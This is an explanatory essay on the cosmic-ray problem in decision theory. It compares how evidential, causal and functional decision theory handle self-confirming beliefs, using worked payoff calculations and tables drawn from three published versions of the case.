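# The cosmic-ray problem for evidential decision theory

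## Two ways of asking what would happen if I did this

The cosmic-ray problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among acts when she is unsure what will come of them. It challenges evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had taken. In the thought experiment, an agent turns down her best option because taking it would be evidence that a stray particle had corrupted her. EDT's main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), recommends the act with the best expected effects. The two theories agree on most everyday choices but disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s.

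When we weigh an act, there are two ways to ask what would happen if we did it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates them with a historical example. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never used any. But if Germany had acquired them, he would probably have used them, given what we know of him. In the first case we hold on to what we know and look for an explanation that fits the supposed fact, while in the second we change the fact and work out its consequences.

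In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply this contrast to choice. An agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she does take the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If she were to take the $1 as things actually stand, she would be $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second.

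### Probability and expected utility

A probability, in this literature, is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident an agent is that something is true. Her conditional probability for A given B, in symbols P(A | B), is her confidence in A on the supposition that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), so it has no value when P(B) is zero. Bayes' rule follows directly and turns a conditional probability around:

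P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / P(A)

Most of what follows uses the numbers from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot feel it. She eats a banana on her way to work with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days. A deficiency and a banana occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a banana without a deficiency has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. She therefore eats a banana on 26% of days, and P(deficiency | banana) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The same calculation for days when she skips the banana gives about 0.03.

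Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing these weights is the difficult part. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. She values passing at 5 if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, and failing at −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails, but she would be wrong to conclude that she should not study, because her chance of passing depends on what she does. If it is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

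So the weights must vary with the act. Under EDT they are ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent takes the act *a* with the highest conditional expected utility:

E(U | a) = the sum, over outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o)

Richard Jeffrey gave the rule its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Much of its appeal is that an agent needs only her probabilities and utilities to use it. She never has to decide what a cause is, and the notion is so murky that Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word.

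### Cutting the arrows into an act

Cheryl's deficiency also gives her migraines. She has one with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on others. Bananas have no effect on migraines at all. A causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, has three nodes:

banana ← deficiency → migraine

The deficiency is a confounder, a common cause of the act and the outcome that makes them correlate although neither influences the other. UC Davis' *Confounding* adds that a confounder must not be an effect of the act. A correlation between an act and an outcome is spurious if it does not come from the act's influence on the outcome.

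Cheryl enjoys bananas (worth 1 to her) and dreads migraines (worth −20). Her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she doesn't. Her conditional expected utilities are therefore roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining. If she follows EDT, she won't eat the banana, even though it is harmless.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the other way of supposing. Writing do(banana) means supposing that something outside the graph sets the banana node to "eaten", regardless of its usual causes. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow into that node and keeping the rest. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain the operation with ice cream and violent crime, both of which rise in hot weather. Days with low ice-cream sales are mostly cool, so they tend to have less crime.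 But shutting every ice-cream shop would cut the arrow from temperature to sales without changing the amount of crime. A randomised experiment physically cuts arrows in the same way, because the drug is assigned by a coin toss rather than according to the patient's health or habits.

For Cheryl, do(banana) removes the arrow from deficiency to banana. Compare the two calculations, with k standing for her state, deficient or not:

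P(migraine | banana) = the sum, over k, of P(migraine | k) × P(k | banana)

P(migraine | do(banana)) = the sum, over k, of P(migraine | k) × P(k)

The two lines differ only in the last factor, which gives the deficient state a weight of 0.69 in the first line and its original 0.20 in the second. Conditioning on the act changes the agent's probability for the confounder, while do() leaves it unchanged. The second line comes to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the result is the same for do(no banana). Under do(), eating therefore has an expected utility of −4.2 and abstaining has −5.2, a difference equal to the utility of one banana.

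In this notation, CDT is the rule of maximising E(U | do(a)). Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes that if people used ordinary conditional probabilities instead, patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and others would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

CDT is older than its statement in terms of do(). In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) weighted the utility of each outcome by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed the act. David Lewis averaged the act's utility over hypotheses about which things depend causally on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these versions make equivalent recommendations in any case that meets their background assumptions. An advantage of the graphs is that they show which correlations remain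 after the arrows into the act are deleted. If the correlation between act and outcome comes entirely from the act's influence, as with the student and her exam, deleting those arrows changes nothing and E(U | a) equals E(U | do(a)). EDT and CDT can therefore disagree only when some of the correlation is spurious.

### The smoking lesion

The usual case against EDT has the same structure as Cheryl's banana, with higher stakes. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, although smoking does not cause it. Should an agent smoke if she would enjoy it and cannot tell whether she has the lesion?

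In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted a version of this story with a gene in place of the lesion, presumably because they expected people who believed it to keep smoking. People who followed EDT would have quit even if they believed it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through a toy version in which smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Smoking has a conditional expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2. CDT instead uses the probability she assigned to cancer before choosing, p, for both options. Smoking gives 1 − 10p and abstaining gives −10p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is.

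Even a weak correlation produces the divergence. With these utilities, an agent who follows EDT abstains if the two conditional probabilities of cancer differ by more than 0.1. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and freedom from cancer at $1,000,000, so a difference of more than one in a thousand is enough. Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker would notice her own craving, and that smoking would then give her no further evidence about the lesion once she had taken the craving into account. Whether that reply generalises is a separate dispute. Taken as described, the case counts heavily against EDT, since abstaining deprives the agent of a pleasure without protecting her from anything.

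### Newcomb's problem and managing the news

EDT still has defenders largely because of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque. The agent may take only B or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

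Conditional on taking one box, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, and would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, the agent treats the contents of B as fixed, finds that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether B is full or empty, and takes both.

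One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, that nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand, and that the agent can choose which group to join. They think the two-boxer repeats the student's mistake, reasoning "better if it is full, better if it is empty" while ignoring how strongly the state is correlated with the act. Two-boxers answer that the student ignored the act's influence on the state, whereas the agent's choice has no influence on what is in box B. They add that a friend who could see into box B and wished the agent well would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. They compare the one-boxers' better record to the fact that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, even though buying the ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

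People still disagree about whether to take one box or two. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's remark that the people he asked "seem to divide almost evenly", with each half thinking the other silly. It also reports that readers of Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column favoured one box by 5 to 2 in 1973. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which professional philosophers leaned the other way, with 39.0% choosing two boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

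In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) stated the causal side's complaint that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, the smoker who abstains either has the lesion or lacks it, and abstaining spares her a piece of evidence without changing her health. In a stranger example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to show the agent what is in box B unless she pays $100,000. An agent who follows EDT pays, because she knows that once she has seen the contents she will take both boxes, whether B is full or empty, and her taking both is strong evidence that B is empty. She therefore gives up the money to avoid learning something that was already true. Lewis thought this irrational, though he granted that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about Newcomb's problem.

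### A third rule

Some people want to smoke in the lesion case and still take one box, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT delivers in the cases as described. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to get it. An agent who follows FDT compares the outputs her decision procedure might have, supposing that each output holds wherever the procedure is run or predicted. Formally, FDT resembles CDT, but it applies do() to a node for the procedure's output instead of a node for the bodily act. A good predictor's model of the agent matches what she decides, just as two sound calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. So when she imagines deciding on one box, she imagines that box B is probably full, and she expects $990,000 from taking one box against $11,000 from taking both. The lesion doesn't model her decision procedure, so imagining that she decides to smoke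 doesn't change her probability of cancer, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by observing that an agent who follows CDT would gladly bind herself in advance to take one box, since that would influence the prediction, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. FDT's main difficulty is constructing the graph. Statisticians have methods for working out causes from data, but nobody yet has a comparable method for working out which facts depend on a decision procedure's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

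## The scenario and its three published versions

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion is flawed as an argument against EDT. If everyone in the lesion world followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the agent's beliefs to be true, she would have to live among people who choose by some other rule, and not know it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the case is badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

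Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. In the thought experiment, one of them can make an agent perform an act that she would otherwise have avoided. The problem can arise even if the agent is not misinformed, because her beliefs are about her own behaviour and her choices keep them true. Three versions appeared between 2014 and 2019, and they differ even on whether the act she avoids is the best one.

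### A machine that would pay to be reset

The case seems to have first appeared in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works on aligning advanced AI systems with human interests. MIRI announced the report on 16 December 2014 as the second of six on its research agenda (*New report*, 2014).

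Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal definition of the best available action, in the form of a procedure that would take a description of a world and an agent in it and return the best action the agent could take. The procedure would be a standard for practical methods to approximate, and nobody would ever run it. They doubted that people who could not define a good decision were ready to build machines that make good decisions.

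They tried EDT as a candidate, starting with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives every other action a probability of zero, which leaves the conditional expected utility of those actions undefined. EDT therefore cannot compare the program's action with the alternatives. One remedy, which they call unsatisfactory, is to make the description uncertain about the program's action. Another is to note that the real world may contain genuine randomness, in which case every action might have some small probability.

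They answer this second remedy with the cosmic-ray example. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. The best action now has a positive probability, so EDT can give it an expected utility. But the agent takes that action only in cases where radiation has damaged it. If it takes the best action, the agent "would pay a significant sum to have itself reset". EDT ranks the suboptimal action first if the damage outweighs what the best action gains.

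The case is three sentences long. It gives no payoffs and no probability of a ray, and Soares and Fallenstein claim only that evidential reasoning "might" pick the wrong action. They use the case to show that undefined probabilities are not the main problem. Even a well-defined conditional probability depends on what could cause the agent to take the action, and here only a malfunction could.

A shorter conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2015), leaves out the cosmic rays and starts its criticism with CDT, but it includes a related problem that uses proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose a procedure rates a program's actions by searching for proofs of what each would lead to. The program always outputs Low, although Med would be better and High would be best. Since the program never outputs Med, the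 procedure can prove that it doesn't, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything. The procedure can therefore prove that if the program outputs Med, the best possible outcome follows. If it happens to examine Med before High, it recommends Med. As in the cosmic-ray case, the rating of the untaken action depends on the fact that the agent doesn't take it, though here the procedure overrates the action rather than underrating it.

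### One dollar or a hundred

Yudkowsky and Soares added payoffs to the case in 2017 and called it "The Cosmic Ray Problem". They first describe a simpler choice between $1 and $100. Eve, their EDT agent, is certain that she will take the $1, so the conditional expected utility of taking the $100 is undefined, and she takes the $1. They credit the point about certainty to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, writing in 1977. The usual defence of EDT is that nobody should be so sure of her own choice, since at the very least a stray cosmic ray could strike Eve's brain and make her take the $100.

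They grant this defence and make the ray part of the choice. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a vanishingly small probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to go to hospital and pay $1,000 for a check-up.

She should obviously take the $100. Whether Eve does depends on what she expects herself to do, which the statement of the dilemma leaves out. In their analysis, Yudkowsky and Soares add the assumption that Eve believes she almost always takes the $1. She can then reason as follows.

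1. I almost always take the $1, and I don't do otherwise of my own accord.
2. So if I take the $100, a cosmic ray must have made me do it.
3. In that case I will need the check-up. I gain $100, pay $1,000, and end up $900 worse off.
4. If I take the $1, almost certainly no ray has affected me, and I end up $1 better off.
5. Gaining $1 is better news than losing $900, so I take the $1.

A ray could also turn a decision to take $100 into an act of taking $1, which bears on the fourth step. But Eve thinks she almost never decides to take $100, so this possibility hardly affects the value of taking the $1.

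Eve's arithmetic is correct given her starting assumption, and acting on her conclusion makes that assumption true. She takes the $1 every time, except on the rare occasions when a ray intervenes. Then she takes the $100, goes to hospital and loses $900. A record of her choices would confirm everything she believes about rays and $100 bills. But she gives up $99 whenever no ray intervenes, and taking the $1 does nothing to protect her from radiation.

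Her belief is self-confirming: it leads her to choose as it says. The opposite belief would be self-confirming too. If Eve expected to take the $100, then taking the $1 would be the sign of a ray, and she would happily take the $100 under the same rule and for the same payoffs. (How confident she must be before the reasoning goes wrong depends on how rare the rays are.)

The paper's other two agents, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT, both take the $100. When Carl supposes that he takes it, he cuts every causal arrow into the act, including any arrow from the ray. His probability of having been hit therefore stays vanishingly small, and he prefers $100 to $1. Fiona supposes that her decision procedure outputs "take the $100". A ray neither runs her procedure nor predicts it, so she has no reason to think a different output would come with a different amount of radiation. Similarly,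 a cosmic ray that struck one of the paper's two calculators would change its display without changing the sum.

If someone warns Carl or Fiona that, as a matter of pure statistics, they take the $100 only when a ray has hit them, they ignore the warning and take the money, which makes the warning false. If Eve believes the warning, she acts in a way that keeps it true. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute her problem to her inability to imagine breaking a correlation between her act and the rest of the world.

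### From the ray to the blackmailer

Both MIRI papers move directly from the cosmic ray to a case of blackmail. In the 2014 version, a program that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has read its source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal, and then sends the program a message in only two cases: there is no scandal and the program will pay her $100 million, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message asks for the money and explains all this.

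Once the message has arrived, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A program that follows EDT therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Because it would pay, it receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

A defender of EDT faces a different problem in each case. The cosmic ray misleads Eve only because she is nearly sure that she won't take the best option, so a defender can ask why a rational agent would be sure of that. The blackmail case doesn't depend on any such expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares, who retell the story with termites in place of the scandal, point out that Eve pays even when she knows that she will. Only complete certainty that she won't pay would prevent it. They had promised less contrived replacements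 for the smoking lesion that a defender could not answer by saying that the agent would notice her own craving. They argue at length that this kind of reply fails for the blackmail but don't do the same for the cosmic ray, which leaves open whether some form of the reply works there.

### Whether the ray changes her mind or her hand

Much depends on whether the ray affects the agent's decision, which is what her deliberation settles on, or only her act, which is what her body then does. The ray might corrupt her deliberation, so that she sincerely decides on the $100 for bad reasons or none. Or it might corrupt only the execution, so that she decides on the $1 but her hand takes the $100.

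The 2014 agent wants a reset, which suggests damage to the agent's decision-making. The wording of the 2017 dilemma fits either reading. The ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she "would have done otherwise", and in the preceding discussion it strikes her brain, but nothing rules out a fault between brain and hand. The dilemma also doesn't specify how she would learn that a ray had affected her. She might infer it from the act, as Eve does, or she might notice that she had done something she never decided to do.

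A post on the forum LessWrong, *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), calls the original presentation confusing and settles on the second reading. The agent tries to take one bill, ends up with the other and realises it afterwards. The post also assumes that the flip is equally likely in both directions. Write ε for the flip probability, the probability that a ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided. The expected payoffs are then:

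deciding on $100: (1 − ε) × 100 + ε × (1 − 1,000) = 100 − 1,099ε

deciding on $1: (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (100 − 1,000) = 1 − 901ε

The difference is 99 − 198ε, so deciding on the $100 is better as long as ε is below one half, which is the post's conclusion. A "vanishingly small" probability is well below that threshold. The check-up doesn't affect the comparison, because she risks it equally whichever bill she decides on.

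This is the right calculation for someone choosing between decisions, but it assumes that deciding on the $100 gives her no evidence about rays. That assumption fails if the ray corrupts deliberation, because an agent who never decides on the $100 unless her reasoning has gone wrong should take the decision itself as a bad sign. Even if the ray affects only her hand, Eve's reasoning still holds if she conditions on the act of taking the $100. The post's reading therefore defends EDT only if her options are decisions and the ray doesn't affect them.

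### The left path and the right path

The latest version comes from an exchange about *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), in which the researcher Abram Demski argued that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose causal expectations for an act differ from her conditional ones. Alex Appel, who comments under the name Diffractor, replied with a case in which it seems reasonable for the two expectations to differ. He called the cosmic-ray problem the "canonical instance" of such a case, so it was evidently already familiar in that circle.

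In Appel's version, an agent chooses between two paths. The left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts 1,000. She slightly prefers the left. She rarely goes right, and when she does, it is mostly because a ray has hit her. Her causal expectation for the right path is −10, since going right does not cause a ray to hit her. Her conditional expectation is −1,010, because if she goes right, a ray has almost certainly hit her.

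Appel gave no probability for a ray. In reply, Demski suggested one in a million, and one in a billion for the chance that the agent tries the right path at random. If every ray sends her right, then about 1,000 out of every 1,001 trips down the right path involve a ray, and the conditional expectation is roughly −1,009. Appel's figure is therefore slightly rounded, and the exact chance of a ray matters little as long as rays are much more common than random tries.

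Agents who follow EDT and agents who follow CDT both go left. The left path is better, and conditioning only makes its advantage look larger than it is.

| Version | Best act | What the ray corrupts | What a hit costs | Where EDT goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | The one the agent almost never takes | Apparently the decision, since the agent wants a reset | A "significant sum" | May choose the worse act |
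| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017 | Taking the $100, which Eve almost never does | Either the decision or its execution | $1,000, if she learns of it | Chooses the worse act |
| Appel, on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, 2019 | Going left, which the agent almost always does | Not specified | 1,000 | Chooses correctly but undervalues the right path by 1,000 |

Appel's agent also has a better reason for her belief about herself. She expects to go left because left is better, and an agent following any sensible rule would expect the same. Eve expects to take the $1, but the only support for this belief is the reasoning it leads her into. A critic who thinks no rational agent would believe what Eve believes can reject the 2017 dilemma for that reason, but would still have to say what the right-hand path is worth to Appel's agent.

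The exaggeration would start to matter if the payoffs changed. If someone offers Appel's agent 20 for going right, the right path is worth +10 to her, and she ought to take it. If she still treats going right as a sign of a ray, she values it at −990 and stays on the left, which puts her in Eve's position. But it isn't clear that she should still treat it as a sign. Appel raised this doubt himself about a bet that would make the right path the better one. An agent might then go right because it is better, so we can no longer assume that a ray caused the choice. If she revises her expectations before she chooses, she goes right and collects the money, but if she chooses first, she goes left and her old expectations turn out to be correct.

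## How unlikely the better choice must seem before EDT errs

Eve's belief that she almost always takes the $1 is too weak to support Yudkowsky and Soares's inference that a ray must have hit her whenever she takes the $100. Suppose she decides on the $100 once in every 1,000 choices, and a ray reverses one decision in a million. She still almost always takes the $1, but when she takes the $100, it is because she decided to in all but about one in 1,000 cases.

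Whether EDT errs depends on how rare her decisions to take the $100 are compared with cosmic rays. Neither MIRI paper gives a threshold, but it can be calculated from the payoffs in the 2017 version.

### From self-credence to the fear of rays

Let q be Eve's self-credence, the probability before she chooses that she will decide on the $100, and let ε be the flip probability. Assume for now that a ray is equally likely whatever she decides, that it always reverses the decision, and that she always finds out and pays for the check-up. The choice then has four possible outcomes.

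| She decides on | Ray? | Probability | She takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | No | q(1 − ε) | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | Yes | qε | $1 | −$999 |
| $1 | No | (1 − q)(1 − ε) | $1 | $1 |
| $1 | Yes | (1 − q)ε | $100 | −$900 |

Eve ends up with the $100 either because she decided on it and no ray struck, or because she decided on the $1 and a ray did. Her probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100, is the second possibility's share of the total:

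P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − q)ε / [q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε]

The same reasoning for the $1 gives:

P(ray | takes $1) = qε / [(1 − q)(1 − ε) + qε]

Each act is worth its bill minus $1,000 times the probability of a ray given that act:

E(U | takes $100) = 100 − 1,000 × P(ray | takes $100)

E(U | takes $1) = 1 − 1,000 × P(ray | takes $1)

The $100 bill has a head start of $99. EDT therefore recommends the $1 only if

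P(ray | takes $100) − P(ray | takes $1) > 99/1,000

In other words, taking the $100 has to make a ray more probable than taking the $1 does, by more than 9.9 percentage points.

When ε is small, this can happen only if q is small too. The second probability is then close to zero, and we can ignore it. Eve is indifferent when P(ray | takes $100) is 0.099, which means that among the occasions when she takes the $100, those with a ray and those without stand in the ratio 99 to 901. Setting (1 − q)ε / [q(1 − ε)] equal to 99/901 and rearranging gives the boundary:

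q/(1 − q) = (901/99) × ε/(1 − ε), or about 9.1ε

So EDT errs if Eve thinks she is less than about nine times as likely to take the $100 deliberately as to take it because of a ray.

If ε is one in a million, then in a billion such choices rays will turn about 1,000 decisions to take the $1 into acts of taking the $100. If q is also one in a million, Eve will take the $100 deliberately about 1,000 times, so rays will cause half of the times she takes it. If q is one in 100,000, she will take it deliberately about 10,000 times, and rays will cause one in eleven. The table gives the resulting values, rounded to the nearest dollar.

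| Self-credence q | Probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 | Value of taking the $1 | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | −$400 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.091 | $9 | $1 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | $99 | $1 | $100 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.000001 | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | $100 | −$999 | $100 |

The recommendation changes when q is about 9.1 in a million, or one in 110,000. Just above that point, Eve takes the right bill but badly undervalues it. When q is one in 100,000, she values the $100 at $9, while Carl, who leaves the probability of a ray at one in a million, values it at a tenth of a cent less than $100.

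Such a rare event can weigh so heavily because of base rates, which also matter in Newcomb's problem. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor who always predicts "both" is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi read the predictor's accuracy in this overall sense in 1975, and that such accuracy implies little about each choice taken separately when one of the choices is rare. Neal avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the predictor is equally accurate about both groups. A similar stipulation wouldn't help Eve, whose body already carries out either decision with the same reliability, 999,999 times in a million. She is reasoning from the act back to the decision, so she also has to consider how rarely she makes that decision.

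### What the check-up has to cost

The $1,000 bill matters only in relation to the $99 that Eve stands to gain. If the check-up costs C instead, EDT recommends the $1 only when the difference between the two probabilities of a ray exceeds 99/C. A difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so if C is at most $99, EDT never recommends the worse bill, even to an agent who is certain that only a ray could make her take the $100. (At exactly $99 and q = 0, the two bills tie.) For a larger C, the boundary is near

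q/(1 − q) = ((C − 99)/99) × ε

With a check-up at $198, Eve errs only if she thinks her deciding on the $100 is less likely than a ray.

In the original dilemma, she pays only if she learns that a ray affected her. If she would find out with probability λ, her expected bill after a ray, 1,000λ, replaces C. The problem therefore arises only if she has more than a 9.9% chance of finding out. In the 2014 version by Soares and Fallenstein, q is zero, so any damage that costs more than the best action gains is enough to mislead the agent.

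The higher the cost C of a ray, the more probable the $100 choice can be while EDT still errs. When C is much greater than $99, the boundary is close to εC/99, the expected cost of a ray divided by the gain from taking the better bill. However rare rays are, EDT can therefore err if C is large enough. With ε at one in a million and a check-up costing $1 million, EDT recommends the $1 to anyone who gives less than about a 1% probability to deciding on the $100. At $100 million the approximation fails because the probability of a ray given the $1 also matters. The full formulas put the boundary there at about 38%.

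The probability of deciding on the $100 below which EDT errs can never be more than 50%. If Eve thinks she is at least as likely to decide on the $100 as on the $1, and rays reverse fewer than half of her decisions, then taking the $100 is no stronger evidence of a ray than taking the $1, so she takes the $100 whatever the check-up costs.

None of this changes which bill she should take, because she runs the same risk of a check-up whichever one she decides on.

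### Two beliefs that confirm themselves

Eve's q is her belief about what she will decide, and she decides using a calculation that depends on q, though so far we have treated q as fixed. The first and last rows of the table show the two self-confirming beliefs. If Eve is certain that she will decide on a particular bill, that certainty leads her to decide on it.

At the boundary, where q is about 9.1 in a million, the two bills are equally good news and EDT permits either decision. Her belief would also be accurate there if she happened to break the tie in favour of the $100 with exactly that probability. But this balance is unstable. At 8 in a million, she values the $100 at about −$11 and leans towards the $1. Noticing this makes her more confident that she will decide on the $1, which lowers the value she gives the $100 further, eventually to −$900. At 10 in a million, she values the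 $100 at $9 and leans towards it, and noticing this raises its value until it reaches the full $100.

The essay *FixDT* calls a belief of this kind a fixed point, because the agent's holding it makes it true. Its example is a robot whose motor responds to the robot's own probability that the motor will turn on. Beliefs near 0% or 100% move towards those points, which are therefore attractive, while beliefs near 50% move away from that point, which is repulsive. Eve's two certainties are likewise attractive, and her point of indifference is repulsive. That point is much nearer to zero than to 50%, so nearly all starting beliefs lead to the $100.

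For such cases, *FixDT* also proposes that an agent consider only beliefs that would be true if she held them (fixed points) and adopt the one with the highest expected utility. Eve would then compare about $100 for "I will decide on the $100" with about $1 for "I will decide on the $1", and adopt the first. This rule gives the right answer, but it differs from EDT, under which she takes her beliefs as given and then ranks her acts. *FixDT* warns that an agent who learns from experience may miss the best fixed point, since learning can converge on a terrible one. Eve's certainty that she will decide on the $1 is an example, because each time she acts on it, she confirms it and gets $99 less than she could have.

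Some decisions have two self-confirming answers because the choice itself affects what is best. The philosopher Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls a decision self-reinforcing if each option would be better than the other, given that the agent chooses it. In one of his examples, someone must choose which of two embryos to fertilise, on the assumption that only the interests of people who actually come to exist count. Whichever embryo she chooses, its interests count and the other's don't. Gallow finds three beliefs in equilibrium: certainty of choosing the left embryo, certainty of choosing the right one, and an even split. Eve also has three, but her decision isn't self-reinforcing in his sense, because taking the $100 would leave her $99 better off whichever bill she expects to take. For Carl, who compares what the two acts would bring about, the only belief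 that survives his own reasoning is that he will decide on the $100.

Gallow also states a standard view that appears to conflict with the table above. He calls EDT stable because its verdicts do not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. He explicitly assumes that her probabilities for the state of the world given each act stay the same as she changes her mind about what she will do. Eve can satisfy that assumption only by believing something absurd about radiation. Suppose she begins with q at zero, so that her probability of a ray given that she takes the $100 is 1, and then comes to think she has an even chance of taking the $100. If that conditional probability stayed at 1, she would have to conclude that a ray had an even chance of hitting her. To keep the probability of a ray at one in a million, she has to lower the conditional probability, which changes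 EDT's verdict.

### Accurate beliefs and a bad choice

Without rays, the same pair of beliefs is much easier to disturb. The post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* discusses a program that knows its own source code and must choose between $5 and $10. Like Eve in the simpler choice without a ray, the program may take the $5 only because it is certain that it will. The post calls this outcome "extremely unstable" because the program's estimates become perfect as soon as it assigns any nonzero probability to taking the $10.

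The formulas for Eve agree with this when ε is zero. For any q above zero, however small, the probability of a ray given the $100 is zero, and she takes the $100. The only problem is at q = 0, where the expected utility of the $100 is undefined. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal statement of EDT, the agent does not consider acts of probability zero. Introducing rays gives the $100 a defined value even at q = 0, but the value is −$900. Eve then fails to take the $100 at any q from zero up to about 9.1ε, so having her randomise helps only if it raises q above that threshold.

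Her conditional probabilities match the frequencies in the record of her choices, so the value of −$900 isn't a mistake in her beliefs either. This gives the critic of EDT a stronger case than the smoking lesion does.

EDT can choose wrongly even when the agent correctly predicts her own decision. In the discussion where Alex Appel, posting as Diffractor, described the left and right paths, one commenter considers an agent who is very confident of going left and then goes right, and calls this "the world model's fault, not EDT's fault". That diagnosis fits some of the agents in the table. With q at one in 1,000, Eve is almost sure that she will decide on the $1, but EDT has her decide on the $100, so her belief about herself was badly wrong even though her choice was right. With q at zero, however, she correctly expects to decide on the $1, and she loses $99 by doing so.

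A better defence is that the belief has to be extreme. With the published payoffs and a one-in-a-million ray, Eve must be more than 99.999% sure that she will not decide on the $100, and past behaviour would rarely justify such confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for learning from experience, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to something that has failed to happen in n trials. By that rule, Eve would have to take the $1 about 110,000 times in a row before she was sure enough to choose wrongly. If she followed EDT, she would take the $100 on the first occasion, when the rule puts q at one half. But this defence is much weaker if rays do more damage. When a check-up costs $1 million, a run of about 100 is enough, though she would still need some reason other than EDT to start the run.

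An agent who can predict her own reasoning is a harder case for the defender. Such an agent can be expected to have an extreme self-credence, because the only two beliefs that are accurate and survive reflection are certainties. This applies especially to the deterministic programs that Soares and Fallenstein had in mind, since a sufficiently accurate description of one gives q as either 0 or 1. Reflection will lead the agent to the $100 if she starts above the boundary and to the $1 if she starts below it, but EDT doesn't specify where she should start. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in an aside that their formula for EDT leaves open how an agent arrives at consistent initial beliefs, and that this may be difficult when the beliefs concern her own actions. Eve's belief is consistent with both the formula and the observed frequencies, so an argument that it is unreasonable would have to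 appeal to something else.

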